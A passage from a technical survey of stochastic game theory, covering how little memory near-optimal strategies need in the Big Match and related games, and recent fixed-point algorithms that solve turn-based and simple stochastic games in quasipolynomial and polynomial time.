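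In the last two examples, adding a second player increases the memory that player 1 needs, but it stays finite. Dantam and Mayr also give a payoff for which it becomes infinite. Some states are marked, and player 1 wins in either of two cases:

- play eventually stays in marked states forever,
- play visits marked states infinitely often, and the running total of the rewards does not tend to minus infinity.

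In every one-player game with this payoff, including those with chance, the player has an optimal stationary strategy, possibly randomised. For example, if player 1 can keep returning to a marked state with an expected total of 0 between visits, a stationary strategy is enough, because the total swings up and down without tending to minus infinity.

The two-player game has two states and no random transitions. Player 2 controls the marked state, where every move has payoff −1. Player 1 controls the other state, where every move has payoff 1. The player in control either stays or moves to the other state.

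Player 1 can win by staying until the total is back to 0 and then returning to the marked state. If player 2 eventually stays in the marked state forever, player 1 wins. Otherwise, play visits the marked state infinitely often and the total keeps returning to 0.

No finite-memory strategy guarantees player 1 any positive probability of winning, even with randomisation. Suppose player 1 is memoryless and returns to the marked state with probability 1/10 at each stage. Player 2 can then leave it with probability 1/20. On average, play then spends 20 stages per round in the marked state and 10 in the other, so the total falls by about 10 per round and tends to minus infinity. If player 1 has several memory states, player 2 leaves with half the smallest positive probability with which player 1 returns. If player 1 reaches and stays in a memory state where the probability of returning is 0, play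 never visits the marked state again, and player 1 also loses.

The 2009 transfer theorem does not apply here because it requires pure stationary strategies, and with this payoff a lone player sometimes has to randomise. Gimbert and Kelmendi's finite-memory theorem does not apply either, because the payoff is shift-invariant but neither submixing nor inverse-submixing.

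## How little memory near-optimal play needs, 2016 to 2025

Blackwell and Ferguson's counter for the Big Match can take about n different values in the first n stages, and so can the score in Mertens and Neyman's strategy for general games. From 2016 on, Kristoffer Arnsfelt Hansen, Rasmus Ibsen-Jensen and their co-authors studied how much less memory is enough. The answer depends on whether the player has a clock, whether the memory changes at random, and whether the opponent can see the memory.

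### Why finite memory fails without a clock

Suppose player 1 plays the Big Match with m memory states and no clock, where actions and memory updates may be random. The strategy is then a finite list of probabilities, so it has a smallest positive one, q. A memory state is live if some sequence of moves from it leads player 1 to stop the game, and dead if player 1 will never stop the game from it, whatever player 2 does.

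Player 2 plays R with probability 1 − ε and L with probability ε for N stages, and then plays L forever. From a live state, a stop follows within m stages with probability at least (εq²)ᵐ. Each step needs the right action from player 2, which has probability at least ε, and the right action and memory update from player 1, which each have probability at least q. If N is large, then almost certainly by stage N either play has stopped or the memory is in a dead state. A stop during the first N stages wins for player 1 only with probability ε. In a dead state, player 1 continues forever against L and earns nothing. Player 1 therefore gets barely more than ε.

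With two memory states, every positive probability at least 1/10, and ε = 1/10, play has at least a one-in-a-million chance of stopping during every two stages spent in live states. After 20 million stages, the chance that play is still in a live state is below 1 in 20,000.

Choosing such a strategy at random before the game does not help either. *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* credits this result to a 1989 master's thesis by Amitai.

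Player 2 wins here by changing behaviour once. If player 2 is instead stationary, playing L with the same probability x at every stage, player 1 can get x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2 by stopping at the first stage with probability 1/2 and otherwise continuing forever. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) adds a third action for player 2 and shows that Markov strategies then fail even against stationary opponents, but a strategy with two memory states is enough.

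Finite memory also fails if player 1 has a clock but updates the memory deterministically. *The Big Match in Small Space* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký, 2016) proved this, answering a question from Neyman. Player 2 can work out the memory state from the moves both players have seen and exploit it. The abstract omits the word "deterministic", but the theorem includes it, and the result turned out to depend on that restriction.

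### Sampling instead of counting

If a strategy has infinite memory but no clock, the number of memory states that play could reach must grow by at least one per stage, because once a stage adds no new state, no later stage can. With deterministic updates, this means at least n states in the first n stages. With random updates, most of the reachable states can be extremely unlikely, so the memory that play is likely to use can grow more slowly.

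Hansen and colleagues used this to build ε-optimal strategies for the Big Match that, for any δ > 0, need only about log log T bits of memory in the first T stages with probability 1 − δ. Player 1 looks at only a small random sample of player 2's actions.

1. Play is divided into epochs, and epoch i lasts about 2ⁱ stages. Each epoch has i parts.
2. In each part, player 1 samples i² stages at random. In all other stages player 1 continues and leaves the counter alone.
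3. On the sampled stages, player 1 uses a strategy of Blackwell and Ferguson's type, with a counter that starts again from 0 in each part.

Epoch 20, for example, has 20 parts of about 52,000 stages. In each part, player 1 samples 400 stages and keeps them secret, so player 2 cannot avoid them. If player 2 plays R in clearly fewer than half of the stages of a part, the sample will probably show it, and player 1 then stops with at least a fixed positive probability. If player 2 does this in infinitely many parts, play is certain to stop.

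Up to the end of epoch i, the memory has at most 4i⁶ states. At epoch 100, after about 2.5 × 10³⁰ stages, this bound is 4 trillion states, or 42 bits, while a plain counter would need about a hundred bits. The saving appears only in very long games. At epoch 32, after more than 8 billion stages, the bound is still 2³² states, or about 4 billion.

The same method works in every absorbing game, but it needs extra bits of memory, and their number depends on ε and on the size of the game. If player 1 only wants a high limit superior of the average reward, the method can use even less memory, growing as slowly as one likes. With so few samples, player 1 may miss long stretches of L when equally long stretches of R accompany them. The average then keeps dipping, which lowers the limit inferior but not the limit superior. The paper leaves open whether a better strategy could avoid these dips.

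There is a lower bound as well, but it concerns patience and does not show that log log T bits are necessary. Suppose player 1 uses f(T) memory states in the first T stages, with f growing without limit but staying below a certain multiple of log T. If the probabilities in these states are never smaller than 1 divided by

T^(1/(2f(T))),

player 2 can hold player 1 close to 0. With ten memory states at T = 10¹⁰⁰, this threshold is one in 100,000. Fewer states force player 1 to use rarer events, for the same reason that a finite list of probabilities fails. With log log T bits, by contrast, player 1 can do without small probabilities altogether. Hansen and colleagues sketch a version that needs at most one fair coin toss per stage.

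### A clock and one bit

In the Big Match, player 1 can guarantee nothing with a clock alone or with finite memory alone. *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* shows that, for every ε > 0, player 1 has a strategy with a clock and two memory states that is ε-optimal both for the mean payoff and in every sufficiently long finite game.

The strategy again divides play into epochs, but player 1 now uses the clock to determine where each epoch begins and ends. Take an epoch of s stages and let p = 1 − ε. Player 1 secretly picks at most one stage of the epoch as a possible stopping stage, choosing stage j with probability εp^(s−j). Each time player 2 plays R before stage j, player 1 cancels the plan with probability 1 − p². If the plan has not been cancelled by stage j, player 1 stops there. The bit records only whether the plan has been cancelled. Player 1 does not have to remember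 j, because the right stopping probability at each stage can be computed from the clock and the bit.

Suppose player 2 has played R r times and L l times before stage j. The plan survives the R's with probability p^(2r), and s − j equals s − 1 − r − l, so player 1 stops at stage j with probability

εp^(s−j) · p^(2r) = εp^(s−1+r−l).

This depends on r − l, the difference that Blackwell and Ferguson's counter records. With the random bit, player 1 therefore stops exactly as often as with a counter, without ever knowing the count.

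An epoch of three stages with ε = 1/2 shows the effect. In the last column, a win scores 1 and a loss scores −p, which is −1/2 here.

| Player 2 plays | Chance that player 1 stops and wins | Chance that player 1 stops and loses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, L, L | 7/8 | 0 | 7/8 |
| L, L, R | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| L, R, L | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| R, L, L | 3/16 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| R, R, R | 0 | 7/32 | −7/64 |

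The order of player 2's actions does not affect the score. In general, if player 2 plays L d times more often than R in the epoch, the expected score is

p^(s−d) − pˢ.

Player 1 therefore never loses more than pˢ in an epoch, whatever player 2 does, and gains if L is more common than R.

The epoch lengths are chosen so that the possible losses have a finite sum while the gains can have an infinite one. Epoch i is about as long as it can be while keeping p^(−s) at most i^(1+ε), so its length grows like log i. The loss in epoch i is then at most 2/i^(1+ε), which has a finite sum over all epochs. Player 1 keeps this sum below ε by always continuing in the early epochs. An epoch is bad if L outnumbers R by at least a share ε of its stages. In a bad epoch, the first term of the score is at least 1/i^(1−ε²), and these terms have an infinite sum if a fixed share of epochs is bad. But the total score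 can never exceed 1, so either play stops or bad epochs become rare. If play stops, player 1 wins almost as often as it loses. If play never stops, player 2 plays R in nearly half of the stages or more.

For ε = 0.1, the loss terms shrink like 1/i^1.1 and the gain terms like 1/i^0.99. The sum of the loss terms converges so slowly that player 1 must continue for about 10²³ stages before using the bit. By then the epochs are about 550 stages long.

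This model gives player 1 a clock and does not count it as memory. Counting the stages without the clock would take about log₂ n bits, so the result does not mean that player 1 could carry out the whole strategy on a one-bit device. The 2016 sampling strategy uses no clock, so its log log T bits are all the memory it needs.

Player 1's choices depend only on player 2's actions in the current epoch, which at stage t covers on the order of (log t)/ε recent stages. No fixed number of recent stages is enough. The most recent stages are not essential either. Levy showed in 2012 that in every finite stochastic game, a player can play near-optimally even if the opponent's actions become visible only after a delay that grows like n/(log n)^β, for any β > 1. With β = 2, the delay at stage one million is about 5,000 stages. If the delay grows faster than n/log log n, player 1 can guarantee nothing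 in the Big Match.

*Absorbing games with a clock and two bits of memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2021) extended the result to all absorbing games, for which a clock and three memory states are enough. Three states take two bits to store. The theorem also covers games with infinite but compact action sets, such as an interval.

### Hidden and visible memory

The one-bit strategy works only if player 2 cannot see the bit. Otherwise, player 2 would play R while the plan is in effect and L once player 1 has cancelled it. Player 1 could then stop only against R, which loses. With ε = 0.1, player 1 would cancel after about five R's on average and earn nothing for the rest of the 550-stage epoch.

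Memory is public if the opponent can see it and private otherwise. Deterministic updates always make the memory public, because the opponent can reproduce them. Random updates let player 1 keep it private. This is why the 2016 theorem about a clock and deterministic updates does not contradict the 2018 theorem about a clock and a random bit.

In *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025), Hansen and colleagues proved that player 1 cannot play near-optimally in the Big Match with finite public memory, even with a clock and random updates. Player 2's plan against such a strategy can be drawn as a table with a row for each stage and a column for each of the k memory states. Player 2 plays L in the marked cells and R in all others. The stopping probabilities in the marked cells must add up to less than δ/3, so that player 1 wins with probability below δ/3.

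The first plan marks nothing. Suppose that under some plan, player 1 still expects a reward of at least δ at certain stages. Each of these rows then has an unmarked cell that play reaches with probability at least δ/(3k). The total stopping probability is at most 1, so the stopping probabilities in these cells have a finite sum. From some stage on they add almost nothing, so player 2 can safely mark these cells too, which gives the next plan.

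Each row has only k cells to mark, so at any late stage at most k + 1 of the plans can give player 1 at least δ. If player 2 picks at random from more than (k + 1)/δ plans before the game, player 1's expected reward at every late stage is below 2δ. With two memory states and δ = 0.01, 301 plans are enough.

Every strategy with private memory is nevertheless a random mixture of strategies with public memory. Before the game, player 1 secretly draws a random relabelling of the memory states for each stage, and announces the relabelled state at every stage. Player 2 learns nothing from the announcements, because each label is equally likely. For any fixed relabellings, player 1 is following a public-memory strategy, which guarantees nothing against an opponent who knows the relabellings. Similarly, each pure strategy in rock-paper-scissors loses to some reply, but a uniformly random choice among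 them breaks even on average.

### Logarithmic memory in every game

Mertens and Neyman's strategy has public memory, because player 2 can compute the score from the play. The main theorem of the 2025 paper shows that public memory with fewer states, of order log n in the first n stages, is enough for near-optimal play in every finite stochastic game.

The new strategy allows the score to take only the values M, γM, γ²M and so on, where γ = 1 + ε/9. When the original rule would change the score by a small amount, player 1 moves it one step along this list with a small probability, chosen to keep the expected change the same. For example, with γ = 1.01 and a score of one million, a step up adds 10,000. If the original rule would add 1/2, player 1 takes that step with probability 1/20,000. Computer scientists use a similar trick, called approximate counting, to count many events with little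 storage.

The score rises by at most 2 per stage on average, so after n stages it is unlikely to be far above M + 2n. Because the allowed values grow geometrically, only about (log n)/ε of them cover this range. With ε = 0.1, player 1 uses fewer than 42,000 memory states in the first 10⁵⁰ stages, except with probability at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Storing the state takes 16 bits, compared with about 166 bits for a counter that goes up by one at every stage.

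Player 2 gains nothing from seeing the score, because the proof that player 1's position does not get worse in expectation conditions on the current score and covers every action of player 2 at every stage. A player can therefore store copies of the memory in several places without hiding them from the opponent.

The strategy works without a clock, in which case the memory bound holds with probability close to 1. If the memory updates may use a clock, the bound always holds. The payoff guarantee covers every sufficiently long finite game. When the paper appeared, it was open whether order log n public states are also enough for the mean payoff defined by the limit inferior.

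The table counts memory states in the first n stages. "Unbounded" means that no fixed number is enough.

| Memory model | Class of game | Enough for near-optimal play | Necessary in the Big Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic updates, no clock | All finite games | Order n | Order n |
| Public memory, random updates, with or without a clock | All finite games | Order log n | Unbounded |
| Private memory, no clock | Absorbing games | A power of log n | Unbounded |
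| Private memory and a clock | Big Match | 2 | 2 |
| Private memory and a clock | Absorbing games | 3 | 2 |
| Private memory and a clock | All finite games | Order log n | 2 |

The upper bound in the last row comes from the public-memory strategy, because a player can also keep that memory private. As of May 2025, nobody had shown whether a clock and finite private memory are enough for near-optimal play in every finite stochastic game, which Hansen and colleagues call a major open question. They also ask whether order log n is the best possible bound for public memory, since the proof for the Big Match rules out only a fixed number of states.

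## Turn-based games as fixed-point problems, 2020 to 2026

Randomised algorithms had solved turn-based games in subexponential time since the 1990s, but nobody had found a polynomial-time algorithm. The advances of 2020 to 2026 came from treating a game's values as the fixed point of a map, which is the point that the map leaves unchanged. An algorithm can search for that point without following any play of the game.

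### A map that barely moves

The map is the Shapley operator. In the three-state game used to illustrate value iteration, state C is worth 1, so only the values of A and B are unknown. With discount rate λ, the operator turns a guess (a, b) into

- a′ = max{ (1 − λ)a, λ + (1 − λ)b },
- b′ = min{ (1 − λ)a, 1 − 2λ }.

For small λ, the only guess it leaves unchanged is a = 1/(2 − λ), b = (1 − λ)/(2 − λ), and both numbers are close to 1/2.

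If we start from (0, 0) and apply the map repeatedly, each step multiplies the largest error by exactly 1 − λ. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes about 670 steps at λ = 1/108 and about 6 × 10³⁰ steps at λ = 10⁻³⁰. Games with chance can need far smaller values of λ, such as the 10⁻²²⁰ that Gurvich and Miltersen's formula gives for ten states.

When λ is tiny, the map may also barely move a point that is far from the fixed point. At λ = 10⁻³⁰, it sends (0, 0) to (10⁻³⁰, 0), although (0, 0) is off by 1/2. If the map moves a point by δ, the point can be as far as δ/λ from the fixed point. To guarantee a result within ε of the values, an algorithm must therefore find a point that the map moves by at most λε.

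That number is tiny, but it takes only about log(1/λ) + log(1/ε) digits to write. A method whose running time is polynomial in the number of digits would therefore be fast enough, and it would also solve simple stochastic games. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, by Soleymani and Farina, calls the existence of such a method a central open problem.

### What one evaluation rules out

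The Shapley operator is monotone, meaning that raising the guessed value of one state never lowers the result in any state. Tarski proved in 1955 that every monotone map from a finite grid to itself has a fixed point. In 2020 Etessami, Papadimitriou, Rubinstein and Yannakakis showed that solving simple stochastic games and approximating the values of Shapley's discounted games both reduce to finding such a point.

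Suppose the grid has d coordinates, one for each state, and N points along each coordinate. An early method needed about (log N)^d evaluations of the map. Fearnley, Pálvölgyi and Savani lowered the exponent to about 2d/3. Chen, Gao, Li, Rubinstein and Yannakakis then lowered it to about log d, but their bound has an extra factor of 5^d. They also proved that every method, even a randomised one, needs at least (log N)^(Ω(log d)) evaluations in the worst case. An algorithm that evaluates the map and uses only its monotonicity therefore cannot run in polynomial time.

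The operator is also nonexpansive, so finding an approximate fixed point takes far fewer evaluations. Chen, Li and Yannakakis showed in 2024 that O(d² log(1/ε)) evaluations are enough to find a point that a nonexpansive map moves by at most ε, and later reduced this to O(d log(1/ε)).

A simple fact explains why evaluations are so informative. Let x* be the fixed point of a contraction f, let q be any other point, and let i be the coordinate in which x* lies farthest from q, at distance D. Suppose x* is above q there. Then f(q) is within (1 − λ)D of x* in coordinate i, so

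f_i(q) ≥ x*_i − (1 − λ)D > x*_i − D = q_i.

So f moves q in the right direction in the coordinate that is farthest off. It may move q the wrong way in other coordinates, and the algorithm does not identify which coordinate is farthest off.

With two coordinates, the diagonals through q divide the square of candidates into four triangles, one for each coordinate and direction. If f raises the first coordinate of q, x* cannot lie in the triangle to the left of q. Each evaluation thus rules out one triangle from each opposite pair. If opposite triangles hold equally many candidates, this removes half of all candidates. A grid with spacing ε has about (1/ε)^d points, so repeated halving leaves one point after about d·log₂(1/ε) evaluations.

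For d = 100 and ε = 10⁻³⁰, this is about 10,000 evaluations on a grid of 10³⁰⁰⁰ points. Choosing q is difficult because the candidates that remain after many cuts form a complicated region, and the algorithms of Chen, Li and Yannakakis need exponential time to find a good point in it.

Feodorov and Haslebacher reduced this computation in 2026 by splitting the coordinates into blocks. If an inner algorithm solves one block for every setting of the others, the map on the remaining coordinates is still a contraction. Choosing q takes longer with larger blocks, while smaller blocks require more levels of nested search. Blocks of about √d coordinates balance the two effects and give a running time of log(1/ε)^(O(√d log d)). According to *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026), this led to the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for simple stochastic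 games and mean-payoff games, with running time |G|^(O(√n)) for n states and input size |G|. The paper also proves a general theorem for splitting the coordinates of nonexpansive maps, which halves the exponent in the earlier bound of log(1/ε)^d for fixed d.

### Quasipolynomial time in October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems in mathematics, according to *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026). An unreleased internal model produced the manuscripts. One family in the *OpenAI Math Collection* contains quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games.

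The manuscript on general turn-based games, dated 5 October, finds all states with value at least 0 in

2^(O((log(L + 2))²))

steps, where L is the length of the input. The game can have any number of chance states. Subtracting v from every reward lowers every value by v, so the same algorithm also finds the states worth at least v, and repeated halving then locates each value.

The collection also covers mean-payoff-parity games, for which Daviaud and colleagues' algorithm took time proportional to a power of the rewards. All these algorithms rely on the structure of the games and on the value operators being monotone.

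### Shrinking a cube

In the same month, Soleymani and Farina gave a quasipolynomial-time algorithm for every map, monotone or not, that is nonexpansive in ℓ∞ distance (the largest coordinate difference). The algorithm keeps a cube that contains the fixed point x* and shrinks every side to 7/8 of its length in each round. About 520 rounds shrink a cube of side 1 to side 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

The algorithm labels each coordinate "low" or "high" to decide which face of the box it can safely move. The label must be "low" if x* lies in the lowest eighth of the side and "high" if it lies in the highest eighth. If x* lies between them, either label is acceptable. The top face moves down by an eighth of the side after "low", and the bottom face moves up by the same amount after "high".

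In the three-state game, x* is close to (0.5, 0.5), and the cube can start as the square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates. The top eighth, from 0.75 to 1, does not contain x*, so "low" is acceptable and the square becomes −1 to 0.75. "Low" is still acceptable in the second round, which leaves −1 to about 0.53. The next top eighth starts at about 0.34 and contains x*, so the label must be "high".

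The algorithm finds labels by comparing slacks, where the slack of a face of the cube is the distance from x* to that face. If the cube has centre q and half-side t, the two faces in coordinate i have slacks t + (x*_i − q_i) and t − (x*_i − q_i). The largest and smallest slacks therefore belong to the coordinate in which x* is farthest from q. One evaluation at q shows the direction of x* from q in that coordinate, so it labels these two faces correctly.

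However, the evaluation labels a face reliably only if its slack is within a tiny margin of the largest or smallest slack. This margin shrinks in proportion to λ, but the algorithm needs a margin of an eighth of the side.

The algorithm can widen the margin by moving faces by known amounts and labelling them again. It moves every face labelled "low" outward by the current margin and gets new labels, then moves every face labelled "high" inward and gets labels a third time. The majority vote of the three labellings is correct for twice the margin. Repeating this until the margin is wide enough takes a number of calls proportional to 1/λ, which is as slow as plain iteration.

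### Recursion and majority votes

Moving faces separately also turns the cube into a box with unequal sides, where an evaluation at the centre no longer works. Soleymani and Farina handle such a box by recursion on half of the coordinates:

1. Take t to be the median of the half-sides. A coordinate is narrow if its half-side is below t and wide if it is above t. At most half of the coordinates are narrow, and at most half are wide.
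2. Hold all other coordinates at the centre of the box and find the fixed point of f in the narrow coordinates alone. Do the same for the wide coordinates.
3. Combine the two answers into one point x, after moving each coordinate into a range around the centre whose size depends on t.
4. Evaluate f(x), use it as an estimate of x*, and label each face by whether its estimated slack is above or below t.

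The point x is built so that the largest slack is at least t + D and the smallest is at most t − D, where D is the distance from x to x*. The estimate f(x) is at most (1 − λ)D from x*, so the estimated slacks of the extreme faces fall on the correct sides of t.

To widen the margin faster, Soleymani and Farina adapt AdaBoost, a machine learning method that combines weak predictions into a strong one. Suppose each of n items has a true label of +1 or −1, and a weak labeller gets at least three quarters of the items right by weight, whatever weights we choose. AdaBoost gives every item a starting weight of 1. After each round of labelling, it multiplies the weight of every wrongly labelled item by √3 and divides the weight of every other item by √3. This reduces the total weight by a factor of at least 2/√3, about 1.155. If at least half of an item's labels so far are wrong, its weight is at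 least 1, so once the total falls below 1, the majority label is right for every item. For 1,000 items this takes about 50 rounds.

AdaBoost needs the true labels to update the weights, but they are unknown here. The algorithm instead keeps an upper bound, called the budget, on the total weight of the faces near each extreme. In each round it calls itself with a much smaller margin and three quarters of the budget. If the true weight fits within this smaller budget, these calls are reliable, and the algorithm can label the extreme faces directly. Otherwise the true weight near the extreme is more than three quarters of the budget. A single call with half the margin and the full budget then labels that weight correctly, so the mislabeled weight is at most a quarter of the budget, and the budget falls by the AdaBoost factor.

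Only one call keeps the budget unchanged, and it halves the margin. All other calls reduce the budget by a constant factor, which can happen only about log d times in a row of nested calls. This gives about (log(1/(λε)))^(O(log d)) calls for one accurate labelling. Each call solves two problems with half as many coordinates, and the number of coordinates can be halved log d times. The total running time is

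(log(1/(λε)))^(O(log² d)).

When the number of digits of λ and ε is polynomial in d, this bound is 2^(O(log³ d)), slightly more than OpenAI's bound for games. Its exponent contains log² d where the exponent for Feodorov and Haslebacher's algorithm contains √d·log d. With a million coordinates, log² d is about 400 and √d·log d is about 20,000.

### Halving the gap between two guarantees

In October 2026 Dorfman and Zwick still described a polynomial-time algorithm for mean-payoff games without chance as a major open problem. In November Lu and colleagues gave an algorithm that solves games with k chance states in N^(O(2^k)) operations, where N is the number of states plus the number of moves plus 2. This is polynomial for any fixed k, including k = 0, the case without chance. The algorithm returns exact values and optimal pure stationary strategies.

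The algorithm is strongly polynomial for fixed k, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations does not depend on how many digits the rewards and probabilities have. Weakly polynomial algorithms may need more operations when the numbers have more digits. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that linear programming had only weakly polynomial algorithms until OpenAI published a strongly polynomial one on 24 November 2026. Lu and colleagues took the central search procedure of their algorithm from OpenAI's manuscript.

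Their method for games without chance keeps one pure stationary strategy for each player, at a discount rate λ. Computing player 2's best reply gives a vector L of what player 1's strategy guarantees in each state. Similarly, player 2's strategy gives an upper bound U. The values lie between L and U, and W is the largest gap between them in any state.

Take λ = 0.1 in the three-state game, with player 1 staying in A and player 2 leaving B. For the states A and B, L is (0, 0) and U is (0.82, 0.80), so W = 0.82. The midpoint y is (0.41, 0.40). Each move from s to t gets an advantage over the midpoint,

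λ r(s, t) + (1 − λ) y(t) − y(s),

which is −0.041 for "stay", 0.05 for "cross", −0.031 for "return" and 0.40 for "leave".

The algorithm then looks for a correction u(s) to the midpoint in each state. In player 1's states, u(s) must equal the largest value of advantage plus u(t) over all moves, and in player 2's states the smallest. The algorithm limits the result to the range from −W/4 to W/4. In the example, crossing and returning adds 0.05 − 0.031 = 0.019 per round trip, so u(A) rises to the limit of 0.205 and u(B) is 0.174. The algorithm switches to the best moves, "cross" and "return". These strategies are optimal, and both guarantee 0.526 in A, so the gap is 0.

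In general, the new strategies guarantee at least y + u − W/4 and at most y + u + W/4 in every state, or keep the old guarantees where those are better, so the new gap is at most W/2. The discount rate affects only the advantages. The map that defines the corrections is nonexpansive but not a contraction, so a tiny λ does not slow the search for them.

Halving alone does not bound the number of rounds independently of the digits, because the gap might shrink for a very long time. But with n states and m moves, each positive gap is a combination, with small whole-number coefficients, of a fixed list of at most mn(n + 1) numbers. Such combinations fall into a few clusters. For example, if the list is 1 and 10¹⁰⁰ and the coefficients are at most 10 in absolute value, every positive combination is either between 1 and 10 or roughly between 10¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰¹. A gap that at least halves in each round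 then spends at most four rounds in each cluster, however far apart the clusters are. The general version of this argument bounds the number of rounds by a polynomial in N.

### The extremal-price search

To find the corrections, the algorithm must find a fixed point of a nonexpansive map in polynomial time. Lu and colleagues do this with OpenAI's extremal-price search, which looks for a point x that satisfies a list of unknown lower and upper bounds on its coordinates. The search proposes a point and receives one sign for each coordinate. Only the sign for the coordinate with the most violated bound has to be right.

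A contraction provides such signs. Let v be its fixed point, and consider the constraints v_i − ε/2 ≤ x_i ≤ v_i + ε/2 for every i. The most violated constraint is in the coordinate where x is farthest from v, and the map moves x_i toward v_i there. So the signs of f_i(x) − x_i are valid answers, and a point that satisfies all the constraints is within ε/2 of v.

The search keeps a large pool of imaginary experts, each starting with wealth 1. Each expert consists of a guess at four demands and a threshold for ignoring small misses. The algorithm proposes the prices (the coordinates of x) that minimise the experts' total utility weighted by wealth. At this minimum, the total wealth does not grow, whatever signs come back. If the search keeps failing, experts with true guesses gain on average, so after enough failures they would own more than the total wealth, which is impossible. The search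 therefore succeeds after a number of proposals that depends on the logarithm of the pool's size.

The pool has too many experts to list, but experts with similar guesses behave alike, so the algorithm handles them in groups and computes the size of each group from a formula. The running time is polynomial in d and in the number of digits of the demands, but the number of proposals is of order d⁶⁰ times a logarithm. Even for a single coordinate, where bisection needs a few dozen evaluations, the algorithm as specified uses more than 10²⁸.

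Lu and colleagues state the consequence for fixed points as a lemma about any nonexpansive map f from the cube [−1, 1]^d to itself. An algorithm that can evaluate f to any requested accuracy can find a point that f moves by at most 2^(−q) in time polynomial in d and q, counting the length of all queries and answers. The proof applies the search to the contraction (1 − ε/2)f, where ε = 2^(−q). Every point close enough to the contraction's fixed point moves by at most ε under f.

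| Method | Year | Cost for d coordinates and error ε |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated application, contractions only | 1922 | (1/λ)·log(1/ε) evaluations |
| Shellman and Sikorski | 2003 | (log(1/ε))^d time, for fixed d |
| Chen, Li and Yannakakis | 2024 | d²·log(1/ε) evaluations, exponential time |
| Feodorov and Haslebacher | 2026 | (log(1/ε))^(O(√d log d)) time |
| Soleymani and Farina | October 2026 | (log(1/ε))^(O(log² d)) time |
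| Lu and colleagues, with OpenAI's search | November 2026 | Polynomial in d and log(1/ε) |

Lu and colleagues use an approximate fixed point to solve for the corrections exactly. They first replace the advantages with shorter whole numbers that give the same result in every comparison the algorithm might make. They then find a sufficiently accurate approximate fixed point, use it to determine which move is best and which limits apply in each state, and solve a linear program to get the exact answer.

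### Removing one chance state at a time

For games with chance, the algorithm replaces one chance state c with a state that pays x forever, where x stands for the unknown value of c. This leaves a game with one fewer chance state. Let g(x) be the expected value of c's successors in this smaller game, under c's original probabilities, minus x. Then g is strictly decreasing and is 0 exactly at the true value x*.

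Suppose that at λ = 0.1, player 1 can stay in A with reward 0.6 forever or move to c with reward 0. State c has reward 0 and leads with probability 1/2 to a state that pays 1 forever and with probability 1/2 back to A. Player 1 must compare 0.6 with 0.9x*, so it matters whether x* is above 2/3. At x = 2/3 both choices are worth 0.6, and

g(2/3) = 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) − 2/3 ≈ 0.053.

This is positive, so x* is above 2/3 and player 1 should move to c. The algorithm makes this comparison without computing x*, which is 90/119, or about 0.756.

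Lu and colleagues run the algorithm for the smaller game with x* as a symbol. Every comparison has the form "is a·x* + b positive?" and is decided by the sign of g(−b/a), which takes one ordinary run of the smaller solver to find. A smaller solver that takes T operations makes at most T comparisons, so the new solver takes about T² operations, apart from a polynomial factor. Each chance state therefore roughly squares the running time, and k chance states give the exponent 2^k. With ten chance states, the exponent is at least 1,024 times as large as without chance.

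Older algorithms for simple stochastic games depend much less on k. Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen's algorithm takes time of order k·2^k·(k log k + n) on a game with k fair coin states and n states in all, but it does not handle mean payoffs.

### Any number of chance states

For games with any number of chance states, Lu and colleagues cite only OpenAI's quasipolynomial bound. Combining their lemma on nonexpansive maps with the reductions that Soleymani and Farina list gives a stronger result, which neither paper states. The argument has four steps and starts from a simple stochastic game with n undecided states, whose chance states toss fair coins.

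1. Make play stop with probability λ before each move, and count a stop as a loss for player 1. The map for this game is 1 − λ times the undiscounted one. It is a contraction of the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ into itself, and evaluating it takes only maxima, minima and averages.
2. Choose λ = 1/(8n·32ⁿ). Once both players fix pure stationary strategies, play needs at most n·2ⁿ moves on average to reach a target or a set of states that it never leaves, because from every state some sequence of at most n coin tosses leads there. Stopping therefore changes each winning probability by at most λn·2ⁿ = 1/(8·16ⁿ), and the values change by no more than that.
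3. Use the lemma to find a point that the map moves by at most λ/(8·16ⁿ). This point is within 1/(8·16ⁿ) of the discounted values, and so within 1/(4·16ⁿ) of the true ones. The required accuracy is about 9n binary digits, so the running time is polynomial in n.
4. Round. The true values are fractions with denominators at most 4ⁿ, and two different fractions of this kind differ by at least 1/16ⁿ. The approximation therefore determines each value exactly. Optimal strategies follow from the values in linear time, as Andersson and Miltersen showed.

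For n = 100, the search needs about 913 binary digits of accuracy, while plain iteration at this λ could take more than 10¹⁵³ rounds. Simple stochastic games are therefore in P. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) lists a polynomial-time algorithm for finding optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games of perfect information among the advances made that week in November.

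By the reductions of Gurvich and Miltersen, turn-based mean-payoff games with any number of chance states are in P too, as are stochastic parity games and the equivalent discounted turn-based games with λ as part of the input. The number of operations still grows with the number of bits in the rewards and probabilities, so the theorem of Lu and colleagues remains stronger in that respect for games with few chance states.

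Soleymani and Farina's list also includes problems that do not look like games. Tropical linear feasibility is the problem of deciding whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution when maximum replaces addition and addition replaces multiplication. It is equivalent to solving mean-payoff games without chance, so it is in P. Checking whether a finite system satisfies a formula of the modal μ-calculus, a logic for describing how programs behave over time, is also in P because it reduces to solving parity games.

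Shapley's discounted games, in which both players choose at the same time, need no reduction because their operator is already a contraction. Evaluating the operator means solving one matrix game per state, which linear programming does in polynomial time. After the rewards are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the lemma gives a point that the operator moves by at most λε, and this point is within ε of the values. For λ = 10⁻³⁰ and ε = 10⁻¹⁰, that takes 133 binary digits of accuracy. The running time is polynomial in the size of the game and the number of digits of λ and ε.

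The same point yields strategies. If each player uses an optimal mixed action in the matrix game built from that point, Shapley's argument bounds the loss at each stage by λε, and the discounted sum of these losses is at most ε. The resulting stationary strategies are therefore 2ε-optimal.

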